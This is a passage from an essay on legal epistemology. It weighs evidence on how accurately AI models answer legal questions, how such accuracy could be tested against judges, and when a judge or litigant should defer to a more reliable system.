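The least favourable results for machines come from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B-v2.6 on the qualifying examination for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, while the examining committee expected more than 90%.

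The models did worse on the written work. The committee of experienced members of the chamber and judges found "cardinal errors" that showed a poor grasp of legal logic and procedure. It said one model's work would be "disqualified outright" in a real examination. One comment was that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which makes it especially dangerous for anyone inclined to defer to a machine.

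These models are now old. GPT-4.1 also took the choice-of-law test and scored 50%, while GPT-5, released only a few months later, scored 100%. The Polish scores may therefore understate what newer models can do. But the Polish examination required candidates to know a body of national law and draft a judgment in proper form, and a perfect score on one American problem does not show that a model could do either.

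A study of American contract law was much more favourable to AI. Stanford University (2026) reports that 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions, some written by AI and some by other professors, and rated the AI answers significantly higher. The full results, in Salinas et al. (2026), show that the professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

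That is about one AI answer in 28 and one human answer in eight. The comparison supports premise 2 for explanations of legal doctrine, a task in which law professors should be at their best. The AI is still well short of error-free. The measure also relies on the professors' opinion of the answers, so a mistake that most professors share would go unflagged.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether AI can evaluate legal answers. Salinas et al. concluded that a second model could stand in for the professors and reliably extend the evaluation to more systems. The Polish judges unanimously warned against automated evaluation because it could encourage overconfidence. The studies may differ because their tasks did, since telling which of two explanations is better is easier than noticing that a polished judgment rests on a procedural mistake.

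### What words mean to ordinary readers

Many legal disputes depend on the ordinary meaning of a word. In an insurance case, Judge Newsom consulted a chatbot about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He found the answer helpful, though the issue did not determine the outcome.

For questions of this kind, the correct answer depends on how ordinary speakers use the word. If they would not call a trampoline landscaping, a model that does so is wrong, however much text it was trained on. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and diverged from human judgments. Instability is a serious problem in itself, because if a question has one correct answer and a model gives two conflicting ones, at least one is wrong.

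Courts also have to decide whether a text is ambiguous. Scher (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo on this in eight cases that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had decided. The model's assessment differed from the court's half the time. Judging whether a text is ambiguous is close to telling open questions from determinate ones.

But with only eight cases, a model that agrees with the court in four could have a true rate of agreement anywhere between about 16% and 84%. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. Scher's benchmark is the court's own view, so the test cannot show that the machine was right where the court was wrong, and those disagreements matter most to the argument for the system.

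*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that producing text is easy for people and machines alike. Text counts as legitimate legal interpretation only if it meets some further condition, and the article argues that supporters of the method have no plausible account of what that condition is. Part of this criticism is about legitimacy, which greater accuracy would not provide. The part about accuracy is easier to answer, because a model that reliably matched what ordinary readers understand by a word would be useful evidence of its meaning, even if nobody regarded its output as interpretation. The results in *Not ready for the bench* suggest that the models tested there were not that reliable.

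Litigation also adds a difficulty, because each side tries to persuade whoever decides the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) recreates this by having one model write arguments for each party and another decide the case after reading them. A judge should be somewhat open to persuasion, since a good argument may point out something the judge missed. But the correct answer to a determinate question doesn't change when one side hires a better advocate. An error-free system would have to accept good points from either side and never be persuaded by bad ones, which human judges do not always manage either.

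### How far this is from error-free

Premise 2 requires only that the machine err less often than human authorities, and GPT-5 did so on the Wyoming rule. Its perfect score does not show that it is error-free, because the score came from eight versions of a single problem, and success on one version makes success on the others more likely.

A system that has made no errors on a test may still make them later. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system answers *n* independent questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 correct answers, that limit is 3%. It would take about 3,000 correct answers to support the claim that the system errs less than once in a thousand questions, and the claim would apply only to questions of the same kind.

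In everyday use, models can fail when nobody prepares the case materials for them. Posner noted that courts are receiving more and more filings in which AI-generated text cites invented cases. The lawyers who sign those filings are also at fault, since they could have looked the cases up. But the model has still failed at citing precedent, a task at which a machine that knew every legal source should outperform any human.

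The evidence for premise 2 is therefore strongest when the parties agree on the facts, the machine has the materials, and a firm rule decides the outcome. The tenant's case meets the first condition, because her landlord admits that he read the email, but it does not clearly meet the last, because an email may be a borderline case of "in writing". That makes her question more like the trampoline question than the one about a car accident in Wyoming, so GPT-5's perfect score gives her little reason to trust a machine's answer.

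## How anyone could know that the system is more accurate

In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 scored 100% and the judges scored 52% against an answer key that two law professors wrote. Such a key is a reliable test as long as the professors know the subject better than the machine does. If the system knows more law than anyone, a mismatch between its answer and the key could mean that either one is wrong. Premise 3 is that people can still know that the system is more accurate.

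We can test a chess program by whether it wins and a forecast of rain by whether it rains. In law, the only check is usually the judgment of another human authority.

### Baseball and bail

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) looked for ways to show that a machine judges more accurately than people do. He began with minor-league baseball, where a radar system called balls and strikes by tracking whether each pitch crossed the strike zone, an area above home plate. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong. The machine is precise to within fractions of an inch, and even people who want to keep human umpires concede that it is more accurate.

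But the radar's advantage is in locating the ball, which is a question of fact. The definition of a strike is less settled. Under the written rule, a pitch that only clips the bottom of the zone's front edge is arguably a strike, yet umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. The league can't use radar to determine which version of the zone is right.

For courts, Hasday says people must agree on the aim of a proceeding, choose a measure of success, and show that the machine does better on it. The best-known attempt to do this concerns bail, where American judges decide whom to jail before trial. Supporters of algorithms say the aim is to prevent flight and danger, and they measure success by missed hearings and new arrests. One study Hasday cites estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of people as judges do.

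Critics reply that people miss hearings because a child is ill or they forgot the date, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. Even if missed hearings and arrests were sound measures, predicting what a defendant will do doesn't answer a question of law. Accuracy is harder to establish in other areas, such as contract interpretation. Courts broadly agree that the aim is to find what the parties intended, but Hasday sees no way to measure whether a court has found it.

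### Agreement with courts

The simplest test is to give the system cases that courts have already decided and count how often it reaches the same result. Suppose that every question has one correct answer, yes or no. The system is right with probability *a*, a panel of judges is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ah*. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). So:

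agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

For an error-free system, *a* = 1 and the formula reduces to *h*. If the panel is right 85% of the time, a program that copies the panel scores 100%, but a perfect system scores 85% because it is marked wrong on every question the panel got wrong.

| System | True accuracy | Agreement with a panel that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 100% | 85% |
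| Better than the panel | 95% | 81.5% |
| As good as the panel | 85% | 74.5% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of the panel | 85% | 100% |

Apart from the copy, whose errors are not independent of the panel's, more accurate systems score higher. Agreement can therefore be used to rank two systems, but not to establish that either is more accurate than the judges. For example, a system with 95% accuracy would score 81.5% with a panel that is 85% accurate. A system with about 89% accuracy, slightly worse than its judges, would get the same score from a panel that is 90% accurate.

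When Adam Unikowsky tested the chatbot Claude on 37 Supreme Court cases, it matched the Court in 27 of them, or 73%, but he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. *Generative Misinterpretation* points out that he is then no longer using the Court as the standard. To accept his view, readers must trust his legal judgment over the Court's.

High agreement with a court can also be misleading when one outcome is common. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to decide recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It matched the court in 77% to 82% of the 22 cases they evaluated, depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 77% of those cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched GPT-5.4's score under two of the three sets of instructions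 and fallen one case short under the third.

### Reversal on appeal

Hasday proposes a more careful version of the agreement test. Human and machine judges would sit at the same level of a court system and receive cases at random, and researchers would compare how often the court above agreed with each group. Legal systems already assume that higher courts are more accurate, so he thinks researchers could use this test without any new agreement about who the experts are.

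Appeals are a biased sample, though. The US Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1% of federal appeals court decisions, and it picks unusual ones. Hasday would have the higher court review a random selection instead, leaving out cases in which it overrules a precedent that bound the lower court, since the lower judge was right to follow that precedent.

His example is the American immigration courts, where a board of 23 appeal judges decides nearly 30,000 appeals a year, roughly five per judge each working day. In 2005 one federal court noted that it had reversed the board, at least in part, in 40% of cases over the past year. A new reviewing court could examine randomly chosen decisions by human and machine members of the board and see which group it upheld more often.

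If the reviewers are right more than half the time and everyone's errors are independent, whichever group they uphold more often is more accurate. This could show that a machine outperforms overworked immigration judges. But it is doubtful that the errors are independent. Human judges may share the reviewers' training and habits of thought. If so, the reviewers would count the mistakes they share with the judges as correct, and would mark a machine wrong for not making them.

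The test also cannot show that the machine is better than the reviewers. Justice Robert Jackson said of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". That describes the Court's power to end a dispute, which is no reason to think its answers are accurate enough to grade a system that knows more law.

### Examinations and benchmarks

An examination has the same limit, because examiners write the answer key. They tend to choose questions on which they agree, so a high mark mainly shows competence in settled law. An examination can expose a weak candidate, as the Polish examination showed. But a candidate who sees something that all the examiners missed loses the mark unless someone revises the key.

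A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing computer programs. In "There's No Free Benchmark", Neel Guha, Daniel Ho, Julian Nyarko and Christopher Manning ask who makes legal benchmarks and under what pressures. According to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), they treat benchmarking as a series of decisions about metrics, data and methods, made by people with particular incentives. Legal benchmarks are expensive, and much of the data is confidential. A company that sells legal software has an interest in tests that make its product look good, and a law firm that tries the software on its clients' files may be unable to publish the results.

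One proposal is that, with enough money, a neutral public body could do the testing, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for facial recognition. With less money, testers would concentrate on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

This matters for premise 3 because most people would never test the system themselves. The tenant would have to rely on someone else's report of its accuracy, and she has more reason to believe a neutral tester than the seller. But facial recognition is much easier to test, because the tester can know who is in each photograph. A neutral tester of legal answers would still need someone to say which answers are correct.

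### A blind panel of retired judges

Volokh's test tries to do without an answer key. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Applied to judging, it works like this:

1. The testers recruit perhaps ten human contestants of average ability from the group that the program would replace. A program meant for the Supreme Court would compete against experienced appellate judges.
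2. The program and the human contestants each write opinions in the same set of cases, perhaps ten.
3. A panel of perhaps ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which ones a computer wrote.
4. The panelists say which opinions persuade them.
5. The program passes if it persuades them at least as often as the average human contestant does.

To choose a result, the program drafts the best opinion it can for each possible outcome and submits the one it rates most persuasive.

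Volokh tests persuasiveness because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible. Each panelist says only whether an opinion persuaded her that its result is legally correct, whatever she understands "correct" to mean. The test can therefore also cover open questions, for which nobody could write an answer key.

Hasday objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father who takes a baby stroller into a park that bans vehicles, and a reader who is sure at first that the father shouldn't be fined. A brilliant opinion for fining him makes her think the case is close, though she still disagrees with it. A one-line opinion in his favor doesn't change her view. Hasday counts the opinion for the fine as more persuasive, even though the reader thinks it is wrong.

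That example does not support the objection, because Volokh says in a footnote that persuading means getting the evaluator to agree, not changing her prior belief. The one-line opinion therefore wins on his definition. The objection is stronger if the brilliant opinion does convince the evaluator. If the ban does not cover strollers, she has been misled, and the test would not reveal it.

Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. But their experience is with human advocates, and a program that selects its results for persuasiveness might exploit weaknesses that no advocate ever found. A win could therefore reflect either better legal knowledge or better writing. He also uses the average human as his standard, because he wants to know whether a program is an adequate replacement, while Premise 3 needs evidence that the system is better.

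### When the graders agree with each other

Other AI models could do the grading if panels of experts are slow and expensive. Raina and colleagues tested this in the Strasbourg study. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had worked through each step of the legal analysis, compared with the court's own reasoning. The researchers measured agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha (α), which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

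The models agreed with one another far more than the students did (α = 0.41 against 0.09). But the correlation between each model's scores and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models consistently followed a shared pattern that differed from the students' judgment.

The students' alpha understates how much they agreed. They gave mostly high scores and came within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha can be low despite such agreement when nearly all the scores are alike. Their average is also an imprecise standard, so even an excellent grader might have matched it poorly. The study therefore cannot show that the students were right and the models wrong. It does show why agreement among machines is weak evidence of accuracy. Machines can agree because they share an error, just as thermometers all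 set two degrees too high would agree with each other.

*Generative Misinterpretation* divides the problem into two gaps. The reliability gap concerns whether a method gives the same result after trivial changes. One check put Judge Newsom's trampoline question to an older model, GPT-3.5, 1,000 times in each of two wordings. His formal wording produced "yes" twice as often as "no", while a casual "whats landscaping mean?" produced "no" six times as often as "yes".

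The epistemic gap concerns whether a method measures the right thing. A careful survey of people who buy breakfast cereal could produce a stable figure for the temperature of the sun without showing how hot the sun is. The article argues that researchers can close this gap only by comparing a model's answers with an accepted outside standard. A survey of 2,800 English speakers might serve as that standard for the ordinary meaning of words. When two researchers compared ChatGPT with that survey, three of their four ways of questioning the model gave significantly different results. There is nothing comparable to survey for the correct outcome of a whole case.

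### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Agreement can reveal more when there are two panels. Suppose that they decide the same questions separately and agree with each other 74.5% of the time, while the system agrees with each of them 81.5% of the time. Write *m* = 2*a* − 1 for how far each one's accuracy exceeds chance, so that a coin toss has *m* = 0 and a perfect judge has *m* = 1. The agreement formula then becomes:

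2 × agreement − 1 = *m*₁ × *m*₂

The left side is 0.49 for the two panels and 0.63 for the system paired with either panel. If all of them do better than chance, the only solution is *m* = 0.7 for each panel and 0.9 for the system, so we can tell without an answer key that the panels are right 85% of the time and the system 95%. In general, a system that agrees with each panel more often than the panels agree with each other is more accurate than both.

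This avoids the ceiling only if the errors are independent. Judges who read the same textbooks are likely to share some mistakes. A system that had simply absorbed the prevailing view would also agree with each panel more than the panels agreed with each other, even where that view is wrong.

Hasday relies on a similar assumption when he suggests judging a machine by its process. The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem shows that if judges decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one alone. If three such judges are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A machine that predicted how every judge on a court would rule, and followed the majority, would then be more accurate than a single judge drawn at random. He thinks this is already feasible for some motions, because a commercial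 service predicts how individual federal judges will rule on them.

When judges are usually wrong, the theorem implies that a majority of them is even less accurate than a single judge. In six of the eight versions of the car accident case, judges followed the law only about 36% of the time, if the professors' answer key is right. A majority of three such judges would be right about 30% of the time. A machine that follows the majority also can't correct a mistake that most judges make.

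### Mistakes that people recognize once they see them

For questions of fact, Volokh does propose testing correctness. He would show the contestants recordings of witnesses, some of whom are lying or mistaken. The testers would know the truth in these cases, perhaps because they had withheld irrefutable evidence.

Testers could do something similar for law. They could choose questions that an obscure provision clearly settles, and see how often the system and judges find the provision. Judges might well miss it, but every competent lawyer who read it would accept the answer, so testers could grade the responses without dispute. If the system found far more of these provisions than judges did, people would know that it was better at this kind of question.

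Volokh admits that planted cases do not represent all disputes, but he asks why anyone should trust a machine less than humans on other disputes if it does as well as humans on the planted ones. In law, the answer depends on whether the other disputes require the same skill. Finding a forgotten provision takes knowledge and patience. Success at that is little evidence that a machine can decide well whether a toy car is a vehicle, which requires a view about how much quiet matters in a park.

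Many of the steps in a legal answer are easy to check. Anyone with a database can confirm that a case exists and contains the words quoted from it. Such checks catch many errors. Stanford HAI reports more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, cases or laws. But an answer can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. In the Strasbourg study, every paragraph of the facts that GPT-5.4 cited was real, yet the students found it weakest on whether each restriction was proportionate to its purpose. In a case about photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, GPT-5.4 missed the practical point, which the court accepted, that checking them all would overburden the prison staff.

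Experts could also record their own answers before reading the system's reasons. If those who disagreed with the system then changed their minds, they would be conceding that it was right and they were wrong. Disagreement would no longer count automatically against the system, so it could score higher than the experts.

The system may be merely persuasive, but testers could measure that risk by having it argue for both the right and the wrong answers to planted questions. Suppose its arguments change the minds of 60% of experts when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. A changed mind then multiplies the odds that the system is right by only 1.2. If the figures are 60% and 6%, it multiplies them by ten.

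In the tenant's case, testers could confirm that the system quoted the statute correctly and missed no later amendment, but they could not check in the same way whether "in writing" covers an email. The best evidence on that question would be that experts who had agreed with the court changed their minds after reading the system's reasons, and that the system's arguments had rarely misled these experts on similar questions.

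## When to follow a more reliable source against one's own judgment

Suppose tests show that the system is right more often than the judge in the tenant's case, and she knows this before she rules. She has read the statute, heard both sides and concluded that an email is not "in writing". The system's answer is that it is. According to premise 4, she should believe the system if she wants the correct answer. Whether she should also rule that way depends on premise 5.

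### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a version of Raz's thesis of preemption that applies to beliefs rather than actions. If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an expert than by working the question out herself, the expert's belief replaces her own reasons. She may still remember them, but they no longer count. In a review of the book, Baril points out that if the expert had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe that instead.

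Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so on her view a computer doesn't need a mind to be one. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accurate predictions don't make an AI system an expert, because it lacks the necessary intellectual abilities. But they think a person who has learned to use the system well can form a "hybrid" expert with it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar criticism by arguing that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Premise 4 requires only this weaker claim, since it is about which answer is more likely to be correct.

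The main argument for preemption appeals to track records. Lackey (2018) quotes Raz's version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose the judge makes up her own mind and then gives the system's answer some extra weight. Raz expects her to make mistakes only as often as the system does when that changes her mind, and as often as before when it doesn't. She would therefore do best to always follow the system's answer.

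Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that the judge could match the system's record without discarding her own reasons, as long as she always gave the system's answer more weight. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. Premise 4 is compatible with both preemption and Lackey's view, because it requires only that the judge accept the system's answer. Preemption is a further claim about what happens to her own reasons when she does.

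### What a disagreement shows

Suppose that every question has one correct answer, yes or no. The judge is right 80% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

- both are right on 760
- only the system is right on 190
- only the judge is right on 40
- both are wrong on 10

They disagree on 230 questions, and the system is right on 190 of those, or about 83%. If the system were 99.9% accurate, it would be right in about 99.6% of disagreements.

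The more accurate source is right in most disagreements, even if the errors are not independent. Questions that the system and a judge both get right, or both get wrong, affect their scores equally, so the system can only be more accurate overall if it is right more often than the judge when they disagree. A judge who knows nothing else about a disagreement should therefore believe the system, even if it is only slightly more accurate. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) says that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. But if their errors are independent, the first person is still right in about 53% of their disagreements.

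The calculation also shows a problem with preemption. If the judge discards her own reasons, she will be 95% confident in the system's answer whether or not she agreed with it. But the system is right in almost 99% of the cases where they agree (760 of 770) and in only 83% of those where they disagree. She should accept the system's answer either way, but she has more reason to check it when they disagree. Jäger describes a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an expert's agreement and one's own good reason together support a belief better than the expert's word alone.

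Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption on the ground that experts have usually already considered a layperson's evidence and weighed it better, so a layperson who adds it again risks counting it twice. That is a good reason for the judge not to treat the wording of the statute as new evidence against the system. But her conclusion is also a useful check on whether the system made a mistake with that evidence, as long as they don't always make the same mistakes. The check becomes useless only if the system is error-free, because then its answer is certain whether or not she agrees. In that case preemption is exactly right, provided she knows the system is error-free.

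### When overriding the system helps

If the judge always follows the system, she gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right. Suppose she overrides it in 30 of the 230 disagreements. If she picks those 30 at random, she will be right in about five of them, and her score will fall to about 930. If she picks well and is right in 20, it will rise to 960. Overriding helps only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely right than wrong.

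Lackey suggests that people would do better than the rats if they followed an authority except when certain it was wrong. Whether they would depends on how reliable their certainty is. In a disagreement with the 95% system, the odds are 19 to 4 against the judge. To overcome them, she must feel certain at least 4.75 times as often in disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. Against a 99.9% system, the ratio would have to be about 250, and a feeling of certainty is probably not that reliable.

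Another of Lackey's policies is to follow an authority except when one knows it is wrong. Anyone who managed to do that would improve on the authority's record, but the policy doesn't help a judge who cannot tell whether she knows the authority is wrong or only feels sure that it is.

### Answers that seem absurd

Zagzebski thinks a patient may stop regarding a physician as an authority if the physician tells him to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Lackey objects that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows, so he must still be weighing it against his own reasons.

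Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because reasons that no longer count cannot be used against the expert. If an object looks red and a trustworthy colleague says it is under a red light, looking at it again does not show that the colleague is wrong. But Grundmann defends preemption by limiting it to reasons within the expert's field. A layperson can still reject an expert's answer if other experts disagree, if it contains a logical mistake, or if it conflicts with findings in another field.

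Grundmann (2026) does not accept absurdity alone as a reason to reject an answer, because true claims can seem absurd too. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be close to zero. *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* develops this defence of preemption and replies to ten common objections.

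Whether the judge should reject an absurd answer depends on how often the system's correct answers seem absurd to her. Suppose a 99.9% accurate system answers 10,000 questions. The judge disagrees with it on 2,006 of them and is right on eight. Four of those eight wrong answers seem absurd to her. If one in 1,000 of the other 1,998, which are correct, also seems absurd, she will find about six answers absurd, and four of them will be wrong. Rejecting absurd answers then improves her record. If one in 100 of those correct answers seems absurd, she will find about 24 answers absurd, and 20 of them will be correct, so rejecting absurd answers makes her record worse.

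An experienced judge should rarely find a correct answer in her own field absurd, so her reaction is better evidence that an answer is wrong than the tenant's is. A correct reading of a statute might still seem absurd to her if it is new. Before rejecting an answer, she could check whether the system misquoted the statute or contradicted itself, since neither check relies on her own interpretation.

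### What the judge may know that the system does not

The judge has a stronger reason to disagree if she knows something that the system has not considered. Grundmann's argument for preemption assumes that the expert already has the layperson's evidence. Jäger doubts that this is always true, and tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route and gave no reason. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may not have known what Bocheński's plan was based on.

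The system has every legal source, so any information it lacks will usually be a fact about the case. Suppose the judge asked whether emailed notice satisfies the statute but did not mention that the lease requires notice by registered post. The system might answer her question correctly and still mislead her about the tenant's case. If judges leave out a fact that would reverse the answer in one question in ten, even an error-free system will give the wrong result in one case in ten.

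A judge who notices the omission can add the fact and ask again. That is usually better than overriding the system, because how the clause in the lease affects the case is also a question of law. If the answer stays the same, the clause no longer gives her a reason to disagree. An omission that nobody notices is more dangerous. Whoever writes the question has to know which facts matter, which takes some knowledge of law. Giving the system the whole file would help, though not with facts that nobody recorded.

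The judge may also know that the system is weak on a particular kind of question. A system could average 95% by getting 98% of 900 questions about firm rules right and 68% of 100 questions about standards such as reasonable care. If the judge is right 80% of the time on both kinds, she should follow the system on the rules and her own judgment on the standards. She would then get 962 questions right, compared with 950 if she always followed the system. She would need evidence of her own accuracy on standards, though, because those questions may be harder for her too.

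Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds exceptions like these into a rule for AI. People should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of the following applies:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been tested
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly did not consider

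Lange presents this view, which treats the system's answer as one reason among others, as an alternative to preemption. In practice the two views are close, since Grundmann also makes exceptions for unshared evidence and for questions outside the expert's field. Under both, the judge should accept the system's answer in an ordinary disagreement. Lange worries more about people failing to notice the exceptions. An AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and its success elsewhere may lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know.

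### When they make the same mistakes

So far we have treated the judge's and the system's errors as independent, but a system trained on judicial opinions may share many of the judges' mistakes. The table keeps the judge's accuracy at 80% and the system's at 95%, and varies how many of the 1,000 questions both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
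|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 230 | 83% | 98.7% |
| 30 | 190 | 89% | 96.3% |
| 50 | 150 | 100% | 94.1% |

The more errors the judge and the system share, the stronger the case for following the system when they disagree. In the bottom row, the judge makes every mistake the system makes, so she can never correct it. Shared errors also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

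Whether errors are independent matters even more when several judges disagree with the system. Suppose three judges, each right 80% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and a 95% accurate system gives the opposite answer. If the errors of all four are independent, the judges are right about 77% of the time. Two judges who agreed against the same system would be right only about 46% of the time. It would take five judges to outweigh a 99.9% accurate system. But if the judges share most of their errors, their agreement is little more evidence than one judge's opinion.

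The judges must also reach their conclusions before they see the system's answer or each other's. Otherwise they may agree because they influenced one another, and such agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### When the system's accuracy is uncertain

Premise 3 is hard to establish, so the judge may not know how accurate the system is. Suppose she thinks the system is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. She should then expect it to be right 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than she is. If they disagree, there is about a 54% chance that she is right. She should follow the system only if she is more than about 57% confident that its accuracy is 95% rather than 60%.

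The disagreement is also evidence about the system's accuracy. A 60% accurate system would disagree with her on 44% of questions, compared with 23% for a 95% accurate one. A single disagreement should therefore lower her confidence that she has the better system from 50% to about 34%. But this assumes she is right about her own accuracy. If she overestimates it, she will lose confidence in the system each time it correctly disagrees with her.

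A clean record helps, but a system that has answered 100 questions without an error may still be only 97% accurate. It would then be right in about 89% of its disagreements with the judge. That gives her good reason to believe it, but not the certainty that an error-free system would. Lange thinks few current systems have the sustained accuracy and continuing checks that would justify deferring to them.

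### Correct belief without understanding

Even if the judge is right to follow the system, she may hold a correct belief without knowing why it is correct. Jäger raised this objection to Zagzebski's approach in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He holds that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together, including how strongly different reasons support or oppose a claim. He called Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and contrasted her experts with "Socratic" authorities, who help others understand a subject even if they do not know the answers themselves. In *The social fabric of understanding* (2020), Malfatti and Jäger argue that fostering understanding is a crucial function of epistemic authorities.

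This does not justify believing the less probable answer. If an email counts as writing, a judge who believes otherwise has misunderstood the statute, however carefully she reasoned. She can accept the system's answer and then study its reasons. Posner warned that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but she can still learn from a sound argument why the answer is correct.

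How much understanding a person needs depends on what she will do with the answer. The tenant mainly needs to know whether she owes the rent, so a correct answer she cannot explain is more useful to her than a mistaken one she can. Some understanding would still help her next time. If her emailed notice was valid only because the landlord admits he read it, she should not rely on email with a landlord who never checks his. Baril thinks that understanding one's own reasons for moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well, but this seems less true of beliefs about notice periods.

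A judge needs more than the system's conclusion. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer without having seen the test results, relying only on a competent colleague's passing remark. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not state it flatly as an expert, because she could not answer questions about it. A judge who has only the system's conclusion would likewise be unable to answer a lawyer who asked whether her ruling also covers text messages. The parties may also be entitled to reasons, but that is a separate objection.

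Understanding also makes the judge more accurate. Without it, she is unlikely to notice that her question left out an important fact, or that it is the kind of question the system often gets wrong. Lange warns that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to check an AI's answers. Checking matters less as the system improves. If the system were error-free and had the whole case file, she would not need to check its law, but she would still need to understand its answer well enough to explain it.

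Understanding matters most to a law student. If she copies the system's answer to an exercise, she gets it right but doesn't learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Jäger notes that teachers want pupils to see where and why they went wrong, not just to adopt the teacher's views. Premise 4 doesn't require the student to consult the system before she has tried the problem herself, because at that stage she wants to understand the answer as well as get it right.

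If the system then disagrees with her, she still has good reason to believe it. Grundmann describes a logic student who is sure an argument is invalid. His instructor tells him it is valid but is too rushed to explain why. Grundmann thinks the student should accept her verdict even though it still seems wrong to him. He can then go back through the argument to find his mistake.

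## Whether being right gives a right to decide

The tenant may have every reason to believe the system's answer that she owes nothing. But the bailiff at her door has a court order, and her belief gives him no reason to leave. Premise 5, that a source people should defer to should also have the power to decide, would close this gap.

That power has several parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's fullest concept of political authority, a state may issue and enforce directives, can impose duties by doing so, and has a right to rule that its subjects must respect. If the system had all this, officials would have permission to enforce its answer, the landlord would have a duty to accept it, and the court would be obliged not to interfere. An argument for one part may not support the others. Sadurski (2006) argues in *Law's Legitimacy and 'Democracy-Plus'* that people do not automatically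 have a duty to obey a law just because it is justified.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz offers the best support for premise 5. He held that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already have reason to do. He set out this "service conception" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*. The conception has four parts, and the system seems to do well on each.

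The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, a doctor should prescribe a drug because of the patient's illness, not because the manufacturer pays her. When a question of law has a determinate answer, the system meets this standard, because it works from the statute, the lease and the email, and sympathy for the landlord would not sway it.

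Under the normal justification thesis, one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) illustrates this with two patients. Andy knows nothing about medicine, so he will choose better drugs if he obeys his doctor, Eboo. Dave is a doctor who knows slightly more than Eboo, but if he is too upset about his own illness to judge it well, Eboo can be an authority for him too. The tenant has both problems, since she doesn't know the law and stands to lose a year's rent. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies the same thesis to government decisions made with AI.

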